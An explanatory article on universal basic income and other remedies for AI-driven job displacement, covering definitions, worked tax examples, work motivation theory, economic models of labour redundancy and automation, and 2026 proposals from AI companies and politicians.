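# Universal basic income, job loss from AI, and fairness to people who need outside reasons to work

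## Basic income, job loss from AI, and two kinds of motivation

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. The English radical Thomas Spence made the oldest known argument for it in 1797. Later supporters have defended it as a remedy for poverty, as a guarantee of personal freedom and, over the last decade, as a response to job loss from automation. Advances in artificial intelligence have made that last argument more pressing, because if AI systems come to do much of the work people are now paid for, wages can no longer support most households.

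A separate debate, in moral philosophy, concerns why people work. Some find their work interesting, while others do it for pay, for status, or to stay out of trouble. Some philosophers argue that nobody chooses which of these motives they have, so nobody should end up worse off for working only when given an outside reason such as pay. The two debates overlap because an income without work weakens one of the strongest outside reasons to work, and people have fewer such reasons when there are few jobs.

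### What counts as a basic income

The usual definition comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity that links researchers and campaigners. BIEN's *About basic income* lists five features. The payment is periodic, so a one-off grant does not qualify. It comes in cash rather than as food or vouchers. It goes to individuals, whoever they live with. It is universal, and it is unconditional, meaning that recipients need not prove that they are poor, take a job or show that they are looking for work.

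The definition leaves the amount open. Widerquist (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, wants a payment large enough to live on, but he argues against including that in the definition, since people disagree about what is enough and the same grant could start or stop counting as a UBI as prices changed. The drawback is that the name covers both a modest supplement and a full replacement for wages. A supplement does little for someone who has lost a career, while a full replacement requires far higher taxes.

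Many of the programs that newspapers call UBI are guaranteed income pilots, which give unconditional cash to a selected group, usually people on low incomes, for a limited time. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* distinguishes guaranteed income from UBI by its targeting, since it goes only to people below some income threshold or in some category, such as single parents. A pilot can show what a few hundred or a few thousand people do with extra money, but not how wages, prices and taxes would change if everyone received it permanently.

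Some trials depart further from the definition. Ontario's pilot offered a single person up to 16,989 Canadian dollars a year and a couple up to 24,027, minus half of anything they earned. According to an explainer from the London School of Economics (LSE), such payments are neither individual nor unconditional. Two single people with no earnings could receive 33,978 dollars between them, and would lose almost 10,000 by moving in together.

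Ontario's formula was close to a negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman made famous. A person with no other income receives the full grant, and the grant shrinks as earnings rise until it reaches zero. Unemployment benefit is less similar. In the United States, claimants must have paid into the system and must affirm that they are looking for work, and they lose the benefit when they find it. Widerquist gives the example of someone who loses 500 dollars a week in benefit by taking a job that pays 500 dollars a week. That person gains no income from working, which amounts to a tax rate of 100 percent.

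### A grant of 500 a month

In an invented village, five people earn 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 a month, or 10,000 in total. The village pays each of them a basic income of 500 a month and funds this with a flat tax of 25 percent on all earnings.

| Earnings | Grant | Tax at 25% | Gain or loss | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | +500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 250 | +250 | 1,250 |
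| 2,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 750 | −250 | 2,750 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 1,000 | −500 | 3,500 |

The tax raises 2,500, exactly enough for five grants. The person who earns 2,000 pays in as much as they get back, and 2,000 is also the village's average income. Whenever a flat tax on all income pays for the whole grant, the break-even income (the grant divided by the tax rate) equals the average. In real countries, a few very high incomes pull the average well above what the typical person earns, so a scheme like this would leave more than half the population better off, provided that nobody changed how much they worked.

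Disputes about UBI often confuse its gross cost with its net cost. The gross cost is 2,500, the sum of all the grants. The net cost is 750, the money that moves from the two highest earners to the two lowest. Widerquist holds that only the net cost is real, because the rest is people paying themselves. A negative income tax with the same rate would send 500 and 250 to the two lowest earners, collect 250 and 500 from the two highest, and leave everyone with the same final income as in the table. The two policies differ in administration. An office running a negative income tax must know each person's current income, so a woman who has just fled a violent husband must first prove that she no longer shares his, while a UBI would keep arriving in her own account.

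The net figure does not account for changes in how much people work, though. All five villagers now keep only 75 of each extra 100 they earn, so some may work less. If the person on 1,000 stops working, total earnings fall to 9,000, the tax brings in 2,250, and the village must raise the rate to nearly 28 percent to keep the grant at 500.

### Displacement and the labour share

Displacement is the loss of paid work because a machine or AI system now does the task. Suppose a machine owned by the villager who earns 4,000 takes over the job that paid 2,000, and the owner now collects the displaced worker's wage as profit. The village's total income is still 10,000, but wages have dropped from 10,000 to 8,000. The labour share, the part of income paid to workers and not to owners of capital, has therefore fallen from 100 percent to 80.

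The displaced worker now ends the month with the grant of 500, down from 2,000, while the owner ends it with 5,000, up from 3,500. The 25 percent tax still covers the grants if it applies to profits as well as wages. A tax on wages alone would raise 2,000, leaving the village 500 short. So the choice of what to tax matters more as machines do more of the work.

Outside the village, displaced people rarely stay idle, because they need money. They take whatever work they can get, usually at the bottom of the labour market, which lowers pay for those already there. Widerquist concludes that automation may cause inequality and insecure work for decades before it causes unemployment. Displacement doesn't always lower labour's share of income, because new technology also creates jobs. That share can also fall without automation. Widerquist attributes much of the pressure on American wages since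 the 1970s to weaker unions and a less progressive tax system.

### How automation became an argument for basic income

The older case for basic income was about land, not machines. In *Agrarian Justice*, the revolutionary pamphleteer Thomas Paine argued that private ownership of land had taken away everyone's right to hunt, gather or farm for themselves, and that landowners owed compensation. He proposed a lump sum at adulthood and a pension in old age. Spence had a similar complaint but wanted regular payments to everyone. Widerquist's argument descends from theirs. He argues that people without property must serve someone who has it in order to eat, and that only an unconditional income gives them the power to refuse.

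Computers became part of the argument for a basic income in the 1960s. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American intellectuals and activists, warned that "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, was breaking the link between jobs and incomes. Machines would absorb a growing part of the nation's resources, an early form of the labour share argument, while the people they replaced lived on minimal welfare. The committee wanted every individual and family to have an adequate income as a matter of right. Its evidence looked strong. American unemployment had been at least 5.5 percent throughout the 1960s so far, and by the committee's count private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 through its own efforts. The committee suggested that private firms might not create a significant number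 of jobs in the years ahead.

That did not happen. In September 2021, during the pandemic, 58.7 percent of Americans were in work, which Widerquist notes was higher than at any time in the 1950s or 1960s. Martin Luther King Jr. supported a guaranteed income as the direct way to end poverty, and Friedman supported it as a simpler form of welfare. The wider campaign for it nearly succeeded when the House of Representatives passed a diluted negative income tax, but the Senate did not pass it. Mainstream politicians in most countries then ignored the idea for thirty years.

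Fear of automation was the main cause of the American revival of basic income around 2016, according to Stanford. That year Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley startup incubator then run by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, began testing basic income in Oakland, California. Elon Musk said in 2017 that basic income would become necessary because robots would do almost every job better. Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason for it that year, which was that a cushion would let people try new ideas.

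The entrepreneur Andrew Yang then made UBI the centre of his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Fortune (2019) reported that the prospect of mass job losses from automation drove his run. His plan, set out in *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* (Yang 2020), would have paid 1,000 dollars a month to every adult citizen. A 10 percent value-added tax would have supplied much of the money, on the reasoning that a government cannot collect income tax from robots or software. Yang put a third of American workers at risk of losing their jobs within twelve years, which would be by the early 2030s. AI companies have since taken up the argument and proposed their own schemes for sharing what the technology earns. The evidence on job losses so far is mixed. According to *UBI was already justified* (2026), an opinion piece on BIEN's site, American employers cited AI for 40 percent of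 the job cuts they announced in May 2026, while unemployment held at 4.3 percent.

Many advocates prefer not to rely on such forecasts. In *The Universal Basic Income*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, the economist Guy Standing bases the case on justice, freedom and basic security, and denies that it depends on robots causing mass unemployment. Widerquist worries that anyone who argues that UBI will be needed when the jobs disappear invites the reply that the country can wait until they do. History supports that reply, since more than nine in ten American workers once farmed and fewer than one in a hundred do now, yet employment grew. He does not dismiss the forecast, because horses lost nearly all their work within decades after thousands of years of steady use. But he prefers to argue from harm that automation has already done, such as the ruin of the skilled textile workers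 who became the Luddites.

A payment meant to give people the freedom to refuse a bad job needs to go to everyone, in good times and bad, but one meant to make up for displacement could go only to the displaced. The 2026 piece from BIEN objects to this narrower scheme because of the difficulty of identifying them. A freelancer whose rates have collapsed may never count as unemployed, and a graduate whom nobody hired has no lost job to point to.

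### Why people work

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci built self-determination theory, which supplies the standard vocabulary for motives. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for a separate result, such as money, a parent's approval or the avoidance of a punishment. Experimenters often measure intrinsic motivation by giving people a task, telling them that the work is over, and leaving them alone with the task and a few distractions. If people go back to the task with nothing to gain by it, the experimenters count them as interested in it.

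Extrinsic motives vary a great deal among themselves. In their later review, Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, arrange them on a scale by how far a person acts willingly. Take a woman who keeps the accounts of a building firm:

- **External regulation:** she does it because the firm pays her and would sack her if she stopped.
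- **Introjected regulation:** the pressure has moved inside her. She would feel ashamed to be idle, or her self-respect hangs on never making a mistake.
- **Identified regulation:** she finds the ledgers dull but thinks it matters that forty bricklayers get their wages on time.
- **Integrated regulation:** that value also fits the rest of her life and her idea of who she is.
- **Intrinsic motivation:** she likes making the columns balance and would do it on a free Sunday.

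She may have several of these reasons at once, as most people do for most of what they do. Ryan and Deci call external and introjected motives controlled, and the other three autonomous. They treat this distinction as more important than the one between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation, and it classes some extrinsic motives as autonomous. Someone who works for an outside reason she fully endorses is acting freely in their sense.

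Motivation differs in amount as well as in kind. A person who works only for the money may put in seventy hours a week, while someone with a passionate interest in the guitar may do hardly any paid work, so needing an outside reason to work is not laziness. It also differs from having no motivation at all, which Ryan and Deci call amotivation. Amotivated people have no intention to act because the activity seems worthless, beyond their ability, or unlikely to produce the result they want. Better pay can motivate someone who works for money, but it may do nothing for someone who is convinced that no employer would keep them for a week.

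Intrinsic motivation depends on both the person and the task, so an accountant who needs a wage to do accounting may need none to grow vegetables. Ryan and Deci add that most activities after early childhood are not intrinsically motivated, so it is normal for people to need outside reasons for at least some of their work.

Many of the field studies that support the theory took place in classrooms. For workplaces, McAnally and Hagger (2024), in *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, report that autonomous motives are associated with better performance and greater satisfaction. This association could arise partly because people come to enjoy what they are good at. In *Work as a choice*, the management scholar Mark Zajack applies the theory to basic income and predicts that people with a secure income would keep working, but would put more of their effort into personal growth,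 companionship and contributing to others. He reasons from the theory, without data on people who receive a basic income, and the prediction is weakest for workers whose jobs offer them nothing they value except the wage.

Their situation raises two questions. The first is what a society should do if paid work shrinks, such as paying everyone an income, guaranteeing jobs, or sharing out ownership of the machines. The second, which would remain even if every job survived, is whether it is fair for people who dislike the available work to end up with less. Imagine two people with the same talent, meaning that each could earn the same amount in an hour. One enjoys the work on offer and does fifty hours of it a week. The other finds it dreary, can face only twenty-five, and earns half as much. The second person may have chosen to work fewer hours, but neither of them chose whether to find the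 work dreary. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives the second person a claim on the first.

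## The case for a basic income if AI replaces human labour

Most people of working age live on what they earn from work. A technology that made human labour nearly worthless would cut off that income even while it made the country richer, and the main economic case for a basic income starts from that possibility. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) examines how this could happen and what should then replace wages.

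### How wages could fall while output rises

The price of a machine that can do a job puts a ceiling on the wage for that job. If software can do a bookkeeper's month of work for 3,000 dollars, an employer who cares only about cost will not pay a person more, and once the software costs 300 the bookkeeper must accept 300 or leave. For generations, workers have avoided this by moving to work that machines could not yet do. Korinek and Juelfs ask what happens when no such work is left. They call this perfect substitutability, meaning that enough machines could produce as much on their own as any mix of people and machines.

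Machines that could replace human labour would do little harm while they were expensive. But once a machine could do a person's work for less than it costs to keep that person alive, nobody could live on a market wage. Korinek and Juelfs call this the economic redundancy of labour. They estimate that if the cost of the machines halves every two years, it might take 2 × log₂(cₘ/c₀) years to arrive, where cₘ is the initial cost of replacing a unit of labour in its most expensive use and c₀ is what the worker needs to survive. If cₘ is 1 billion dollars and c₀ is 1,000 dollars, the cost must halve about twenty times, which takes about forty years. This estimate counts from when machines can do all the work at some price, and it assumes that the cost halves at a steady rate.

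None of this lowers output. Suppose the richest person in the invented village, who used to earn 4,000 a month, comes to own machines that do all the work and triple the village's income to 30,000. Wages and the labour share fall to zero. A 25 percent tax on the owner's income, shared equally, gives each of the five villagers 1,500. That is more than the 1,250 the second-poorest had under the old scheme, but the villager who used to finish the month with 2,750 loses almost half. A tax of about 46 percent would raise the grant to 2,750, leaving nobody worse off, and the owner would still finish with 19,000, up from 3,500. The village can compensate everyone if it can collect the tax and the owner keeps the machines running.

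Few people own enough to live on without wages or a transfer. Korinek and Juelfs cite American survey data in which 47 percent of families own no stocks, even through a pension fund, and the median family's wealth equals about two years of income. They conclude that if labour became redundant and governments did nothing, most people would run out of money and starve. People would need income from benefits or from owning the machines. This supports providing some income without work, but leaves open whether a UBI is the best way to do so.

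### Why earlier automation did not do this

In earlier waves of automation, people remained essential to production. When machines took over heavy labour, people moved into work that needed more thought, and when computers took over routine record-keeping, people moved into more varied work. The new machines also made the country richer, which raised demand for work that only people could do. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that 63.5 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also describe a model in which wages rise indefinitely even though machines take over a fixed fraction of people's remaining tasks in every period. Wages keep rising in the model only as long as the remaining tasks still need people.

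Because human labour has been indispensable since the Industrial Revolution, the record of that period is weak evidence about a world where it no longer is. Real wages for less-educated Americans have already stagnated or fallen in recent decades, and Korinek and Juelfs cite research that attributes most of the decline to automation, a larger role than Widerquist gives it.

Economists often answer fears of automation by pointing out that the amount of work is not fixed. Korinek and Juelfs agree. In their scenario, jobs would still exist because some employer will always hire at a low enough wage, but that wage would be too low to keep a person alive. They respond similarly to the argument from comparative advantage, the principle that a country worse at making everything still gains from trade by specialising in what it is least bad at. The principle does not settle the question because trade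 theory takes each country's workers as given, whether or not they earn enough to live on.

A better hope is what Korinek and Juelfs call nostalgic jobs, where customers specifically want a human, as they may with priests or judges. These jobs could keep wages up if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people when machines do better, and have enough money to pay them. Korinek and Juelfs doubt there would be enough such jobs, but give no estimate.

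The premise that AI will become a perfect substitute for human labour is still a forecast. In 2022 Korinek and Juelfs thought AI was nowhere near able to do all human work, and cited a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by the early 2060s. AI has advanced quickly since. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, and that another year or two of the same progress would probably yield the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Software alone cannot lay bricks or bathe a patient, so the full argument also depends on capable robots.

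A model that Korinek and others built for Anthropic in September 2026 gives some idea of what happens without robots. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI does nearly all knowledge work, and American output in 2030 is 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Labour's share of income falls from about 60 percent to 45.2 percent. That smaller share of a larger output equals 59.8 percent of what output would have been without AI (1.324 × 0.452), so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain. Knowledge workers' pay drops by more than a tenth, while electricians and nurses earn more. Some of the economists who reviewed the model called this scenario a thought experiment, and others thought Anthropic might be underestimating how far AI could speed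 up technological progress. Even taken at face value, the scenario involves large losses for some workers, but the economy still needs labour.

### Basic income as the last step

Amodei fears an economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality, but he does not want a UBI now. He calls lasting job loss undesirable and dangerous, and wants governments to measure it properly and spend money to slow it. He suggests measures such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job, and tax incentives for employers to avoid layoffs. He would turn to long-term income support such as UBI only if displacement is large and permanently lowers the demand for labour, and would fund it through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

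Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework alongside the essay, which ties the American government's response to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Income and assets | Work |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, extended by stages to all working-age adults; wage insurance | Training grants, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance; monthly payments for people who have used it up or cannot find a first job | Help for the worst-hit industries; rules on how fast firms displace workers |
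| Above any past peak | Existing benefits for longer and for more people; possibly UBI, a public wealth fund or worker shareholdings | Public spending on jobs in care, teaching and similar work |

UBI appears only in the last row, as one of several candidates, and Anthropic writes there, "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies". The company gives no figure for that row, but Gizmodo took it to mean unemployment above 25 percent. When Anthropic published the framework, the American unemployment rate was below the figure in the first row.

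The framework nevertheless moves gradually towards a basic income. Unemployment insurance normally pays people in proportion to their old wage. Anthropic argues that this gets harder to defend when they have been out of work for years, so it would let benefits converge on a common floor. A flat payment to everyone without work is fairly close to a basic income, and Anthropic describes the floor as an on-ramp to the larger schemes.

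The trigger is the weak point. If Korinek and Juelfs are right, redundancy may show up as very low wages rather than unemployment, since few people can afford to stay idle. Unemployment could then stay near 5 percent while millions of people earned too little to live on. Anthropic acknowledges that wages can fall while people keep their jobs, and tells governments to watch wages, the labour share and the number of people who have stopped looking for work, but sets no thresholds for them.

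Korinek and Juelfs want to introduce a modest UBI now, without waiting for a trigger, and index it to the part of national income that does not go to labour, so that it grows automatically if machines replace workers. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, non-labour income would rise from $40 to about $73 for every $100 of output that the economy would have produced without AI, so the grant would grow by about 81 percent while output grew by 32 percent. If AI turned out to matter little, the grant would stay small. Starting early would also test the payment system. Anthropic points out that many American states' unemployment systems were overwhelmed by claims during the pandemic and took months to deliver emergency extensions.

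Starting early also has a political advantage. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, that nobody yet knows who will benefit from AI, and that those who do may later ask why they should pay for other people's problems. In insurance, people likewise agree to share a loss before they know who will suffer it. Korinek and Juelfs observe that nobody can buy private insurance against technology making their skills worthless, and they see public benefits as the substitute.

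### Why pay everyone?

Korinek and Juelfs accept that targeted benefits do more good per dollar today. If ten households in a hundred need help, paying all hundred sends 90 percent of the money to people who could manage without it, and the government then has to recover that money in tax. If ninety need help, only 10 percent goes to people who don't need it, and checking who qualifies takes effort for little gain. Checking would also become more difficult, because capital income is harder for officials to trace than wages. And a grant that everyone receives carries no stigma.

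People displaced by AI are hard to identify even when they have clearly lost a job, because they must still prove the cause. Rogelberg reports that Amazon announced 16,000 corporate job cuts in January 2026, after 14,000 the previous October, and that the company had said the cuts were not about AI. A programmer who lost a job there could hardly prove that AI was the cause. Ordinary unemployment insurance does not depend on why a job disappeared, but Marinescu notes that its work-history rule excludes many young people and the long-term unemployed.

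Defenders of UBI also stress that, unlike unemployment benefit, it continues when the recipient finds a job. Wage insurance shares part of this advantage because it also continues after people return to work, but it depends on a previous wage, and Anthropic's version is temporary.

Korinek and Juelfs go further and see no loss if some recipients stop working. In their model a person values free time and also values spending above the survival minimum c₀. Someone with an unearned income of T, enough to live on, should take a job only if it pays more than

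w̄(T) = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

Here v′(1) is the value of the first bit of free time given up, and u′(T − c₀) is the value of an extra dollar. An extra dollar means less to a person who already has plenty, so the threshold rises with T. If the value of money is logarithmic, as is commonly assumed, doubling what a person has left after necessities doubles the lowest wage they should accept. As machines raise unearned incomes and push wages down, more people's wages fall below their thresholds, beginning with those whose labour is worth least.

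Korinek and Juelfs conclude that society should phase out work starting with the least productive workers, whom present welfare systems often push into jobs. Anyone who enjoys working could carry on. While labour still has some value, those who do would also be paid more, because employers would be competing for fewer workers. The conclusion depends on counting everyone's welfare equally, and it gives no weight to any duty to contribute.

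### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk thinks large payments are coming anyway. He expected a UBI in 2016 and 2017, but by 2023 he was saying that the world would have "universal high income" instead, without explaining the difference (Gioino, 2026, *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*). In April 2026 he wrote on X that federal cheques providing such an income were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI (Colliander, 2026, *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*). In late September, at the White House, he said that AI would transform jobs, not destroy them, but he still called universal high income the most likely outcome (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). His forecast therefore depends more on abundance than on job loss.

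In a July interview with *The Economist*, Elon Musk said that the Treasury should "issue people checks", but Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, notes that he named no amount, eligibility rules, source of money or timetable. Musk also predicted in the interview that money would not matter by 2036, which makes the purpose of the cheques unclear.

Musk argues that a government could hand out more money without pushing up prices, because AI and robots will produce goods faster than people can consume them. He is partly right, since a growing economy does need more money, but the amount is small. Suppose people want to hold cash and deposits worth a fifth of a year's output, and output grows by 15 percent a year, the pace reached in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The government could then create new money worth about 3 percent of a year's output without raising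 prices. Wages now make up about 60 percent of output, so if they disappeared, nearly all of the money to replace them would have to come from taxes or public ownership of the machines, neither of which Musk has proposed as a way to fund the payments.

### What governments have said

Ministers in Britain and Germany have publicly raised the idea, but in weaker terms than the headlines suggest. Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the country would have to think carefully about how to "soft-land those industries that go away". He mentioned "some sort of UBI" together with lifelong learning so that people could retrain, and had earlier suggested a tax on technology companies to pay for it. Rogelberg's headline describes him as calling for a basic income, but her article mentions no bill, budget or trial.

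In November a journalist asked German Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether the country would need a basic income if AI eliminated jobs. The official position of his conservative party, the CDU, is that it would not. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) quotes Merz as saying that he had long had reservations about the idea and saw many drawbacks, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about such questions in the coming years. The newspaper read this as a hint of sympathy, though Merz committed only to thinking about the question.

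His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had been more favourable in October, when he wanted to keep examining a basic income as an answer to upheaval in the labour market, according to the wire report *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026). The same week, experts quoted in Kipper's *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (2026) said that a proposed AI tax to support social insurance would miss the cause of the system's crisis and threaten medium-sized firms. Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work* (2026), on BIEN's site, welcomes both politicians' remarks but cannot point to any policy. The forecast it cites from Germany's employment agency, of about 800,000 jobs lost to AI over fifteen years and a similar number created, is also much milder than the end of paid work.

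Both countries face a difficulty that American proposals can ignore. Korinek and Juelfs expect the largest gains to go to the companies that build the machines and to those companies' home countries. A government whose workers lose their wages to foreign software has less to tax, and nobody has the power to tax those gains worldwide. Their argument implies a UBI that covers everyone on earth, which they call extremely difficult but not unthinkable.

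### Who is making the case

Several of the most vocal participants in this debate have money at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic released its framework just as it and OpenAI were moving towards selling shares to the public. Such a company benefits when investors believe its product can do most human work. Musk's Tesla makes the robots that his prediction relies on. The promise of a future income may also make the public less likely to demand that companies slow down.

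Some of Anthropic's proposals would cost it money, including possible levies on AI use and limits on how fast firms replace workers, although it insists that any limits bind its competitors too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, Anthropic also pledges 350 million dollars for policy research and fellowships. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once a leading sponsor of basic income trials, no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough and prefers to give citizens a stake in what AI earns. Korinek and Juelfs published the economic argument in 2022, before these companies' campaigns, though Korinek has since worked with Anthropic.

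Knight also quotes Robert Reich, a former American labour secretary, who hopes that AI's leaders will share the gains once they see that they need customers with money to spend. But Korinek and Juelfs point out that an economy can keep growing while machines produce mainly for other machines, with server farms replacing farms, so its owners might not need most of the public as customers. In that case, a basic income would depend on voters being able to tax the owners rather than on the owners' interest in paying.

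## The case for other economic remedies

### Owning a share of the machines

A basic income paid out of taxes lasts only as long as voters can keep taxing the owners of the machines. If citizens owned some of the machines, part of the income would already be theirs. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a version of this, a public wealth fund that would give each citizen a share of its assets or returns. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in them and in other firms that adopt AI. The closest existing model is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue.

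OpenAI proposes the fund because it expects most of the gains from AI to go to people who own shares. Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all equities, and quotes OpenAI's promise of a stake for every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets". The Decoder noted that OpenAI listed itself among the firms where the gains might concentrate. But OpenAI did not specify who would pay into the fund or how much, and it calls the ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

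Sam Altman began to support collective ownership only recently. He had backed a trial that paid more than 3,000 people between 50 and 1,000 dollars a month, according to TechSpot. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates his change of view to an April 30, 2026 interview with the head of *The Atlantic*. He still thought cash could be useful, but Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as saying that a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

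Sam Altman has suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a slice of the computing capacity of a future OpenAI model to use, resell or donate to cancer research (Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*). If a slice were a fixed quantity of computing, it would lose value as computing got cheaper. If the price halved every two years, the pace Korinek and Juelfs use for machines in general, a slice worth 1,000 dollars today would sell for about 31 dollars in ten years. A fixed percentage of all capacity would hold its value better. Either way, most people would presumably sell their slice, and their cash income would then vary with the market. Weeks's political objection is that private schemes like this could make people dependent on a company for what they should be able to claim as citizens.

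A fund's payout rises and falls with earnings, unlike a fixed grant. In the invented village where one person's machines earn 30,000 a month, a fund that owned a quarter of the machines would receive 7,500 and pay each of the five villagers 1,500. A 25 percent tax on the machines' earnings would pay for the same grant. If those earnings halve, the fund pays 750 each, while a government that had promised 1,500 must double its tax rate to 50 percent. If the earnings double instead, the fund pays 3,000 each, with no vote needed.

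This makes the fund a reasonable hedge against AI. It pays most when machines are most profitable, which is also when wages are likely to suffer. If AI falls short of expectations, the dividend is small but people still have their jobs. The fund is a worse hedge against an ordinary recession, when share prices and employment can fall together, and a varying dividend is hard to live on for someone with a fixed rent.

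The sums on offer also vary enormously:

| Proposal | What the public would get | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer to the US government, July 2026 | 5% of OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion | About $6, if the shares paid 5% |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50% of the largest AI companies, worth $7 trillion | Just over $1,000, if the shares paid 5% |
| Altman's earlier American Equity Fund | Shares worth 2.5% of each large company every year, plus a land tax | $13,500 after ten years |

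The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) gives the value of the first stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants other AI companies to hand over similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that none had indicated it would. OpenAI made the offer while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models, so it had reasons to be generous that had little to do with displaced workers.

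Sanders's office sets out his calculation in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5 percent dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion, shared among some 340 million people. But a share pays a dividend only if the company has money to distribute, and in June neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable. Asked about this, Sanders replied, "We will see what happens" (Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*). The fund could sell shares to pay people, but it would then own less each year. Altman told Sanders that he accepted public ownership in principle but not a 50 percent stake. Altman's own older plan, a levy of 2.5 percent a year paid in shares, would give the public a little over a fifth of each company after ten years and half after about 28, if the fund never sold any.

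Supporters of UBI can reply that a regular cash dividend, paid equally to every citizen with no conditions, meets BIEN's definition of a basic income. On that view, Altman has changed his mind about how to fund a UBI and how steady it should be. Korinek and Juelfs's proposal, a grant indexed to non-labour income, would also grow as machines replaced workers, without the government owning shares. Ownership adds a claim that a later parliament could not remove simply by cutting a tax, though it could sell the fund.

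### The layoff trap

Dividends and grants both reach people after their jobs have gone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that many of those jobs should not be cut, even from the point of view of the firms' owners. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but because workers are also customers, the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the market.

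In a simple example, ten identical firms (N = 10) each pay a person 100 to do a task that AI can do for 50, so the saving on each task, s, is 50. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products, and a displaced worker recovers 20 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits. Each layoff therefore costs the worker 80 and reduces the ten firms' combined sales by 40, which is ℓ. The firms split sales equally, so the one that made the layoff loses ℓ/N, or 4.

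Some tasks are harder to hand over to AI than others. In the model, the cost of converting the next task rises steadily with the share already converted, at a rate k. With k = 100, a firm that has automated 30 percent of its tasks pays 30 to convert the next one. It goes on until that cost eats up the saving, less its own part of the lost sales:

share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k = (50 − 4) / 100 = 46%

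If the ten firms decided together, they would count all of the lost sales:

share they would choose jointly = (s − ℓ) / k = (50 − 40) / 100 = 10%

For every 100 the firms used to pay in wages, profit rises by 0.5 if all ten firms automate 10 percent of tasks and falls by about 6 if they all automate 46 percent. Workers' income falls from 100 to 92 in the first case and to about 63 in the second. Every firm can foresee this, but none has a reason to hold back alone. If one firm stopped at 10 percent while the other nine went to 46, its profit would fall by about 12.5 instead of 6, because it would lose sales without getting the savings from further automation. An agreement among all ten would solve the problem, but each firm would gain by breaking it.

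Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 10 percent because it would bear the whole loss of customers, while two competing firms would each automate 30 percent and a hundred would each automate nearly 50 percent.

Putting different policies into the model with the same numbers gives these results:

| Policy | Each firm automates | Firms would jointly choose |
|---|---|---|
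| None | 46% | 10% |
| A fixed UBI, whatever its size | 46% | 10% |
| A tax on profits, with the money paid out as a fixed sum | 46% | 10% |
| Half of all profits paid to workers | 45% | 10% |
| Wage insurance or retraining that replaces 60% of lost pay instead of 20% | 48% | 30% |
| A tax of 36 on each automated task | 10% | 10% |

A UBI leaves the 46 percent unchanged because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. It could even do slight harm, because higher sales might attract more firms, and with twenty firms instead of ten, each would automate 48 percent. The tax of 36 works because it charges each firm for the part of the lost demand that falls on its rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only such a tax fully corrects the problem. They would spend the proceeds on displaced workers, preferably with some for retraining.

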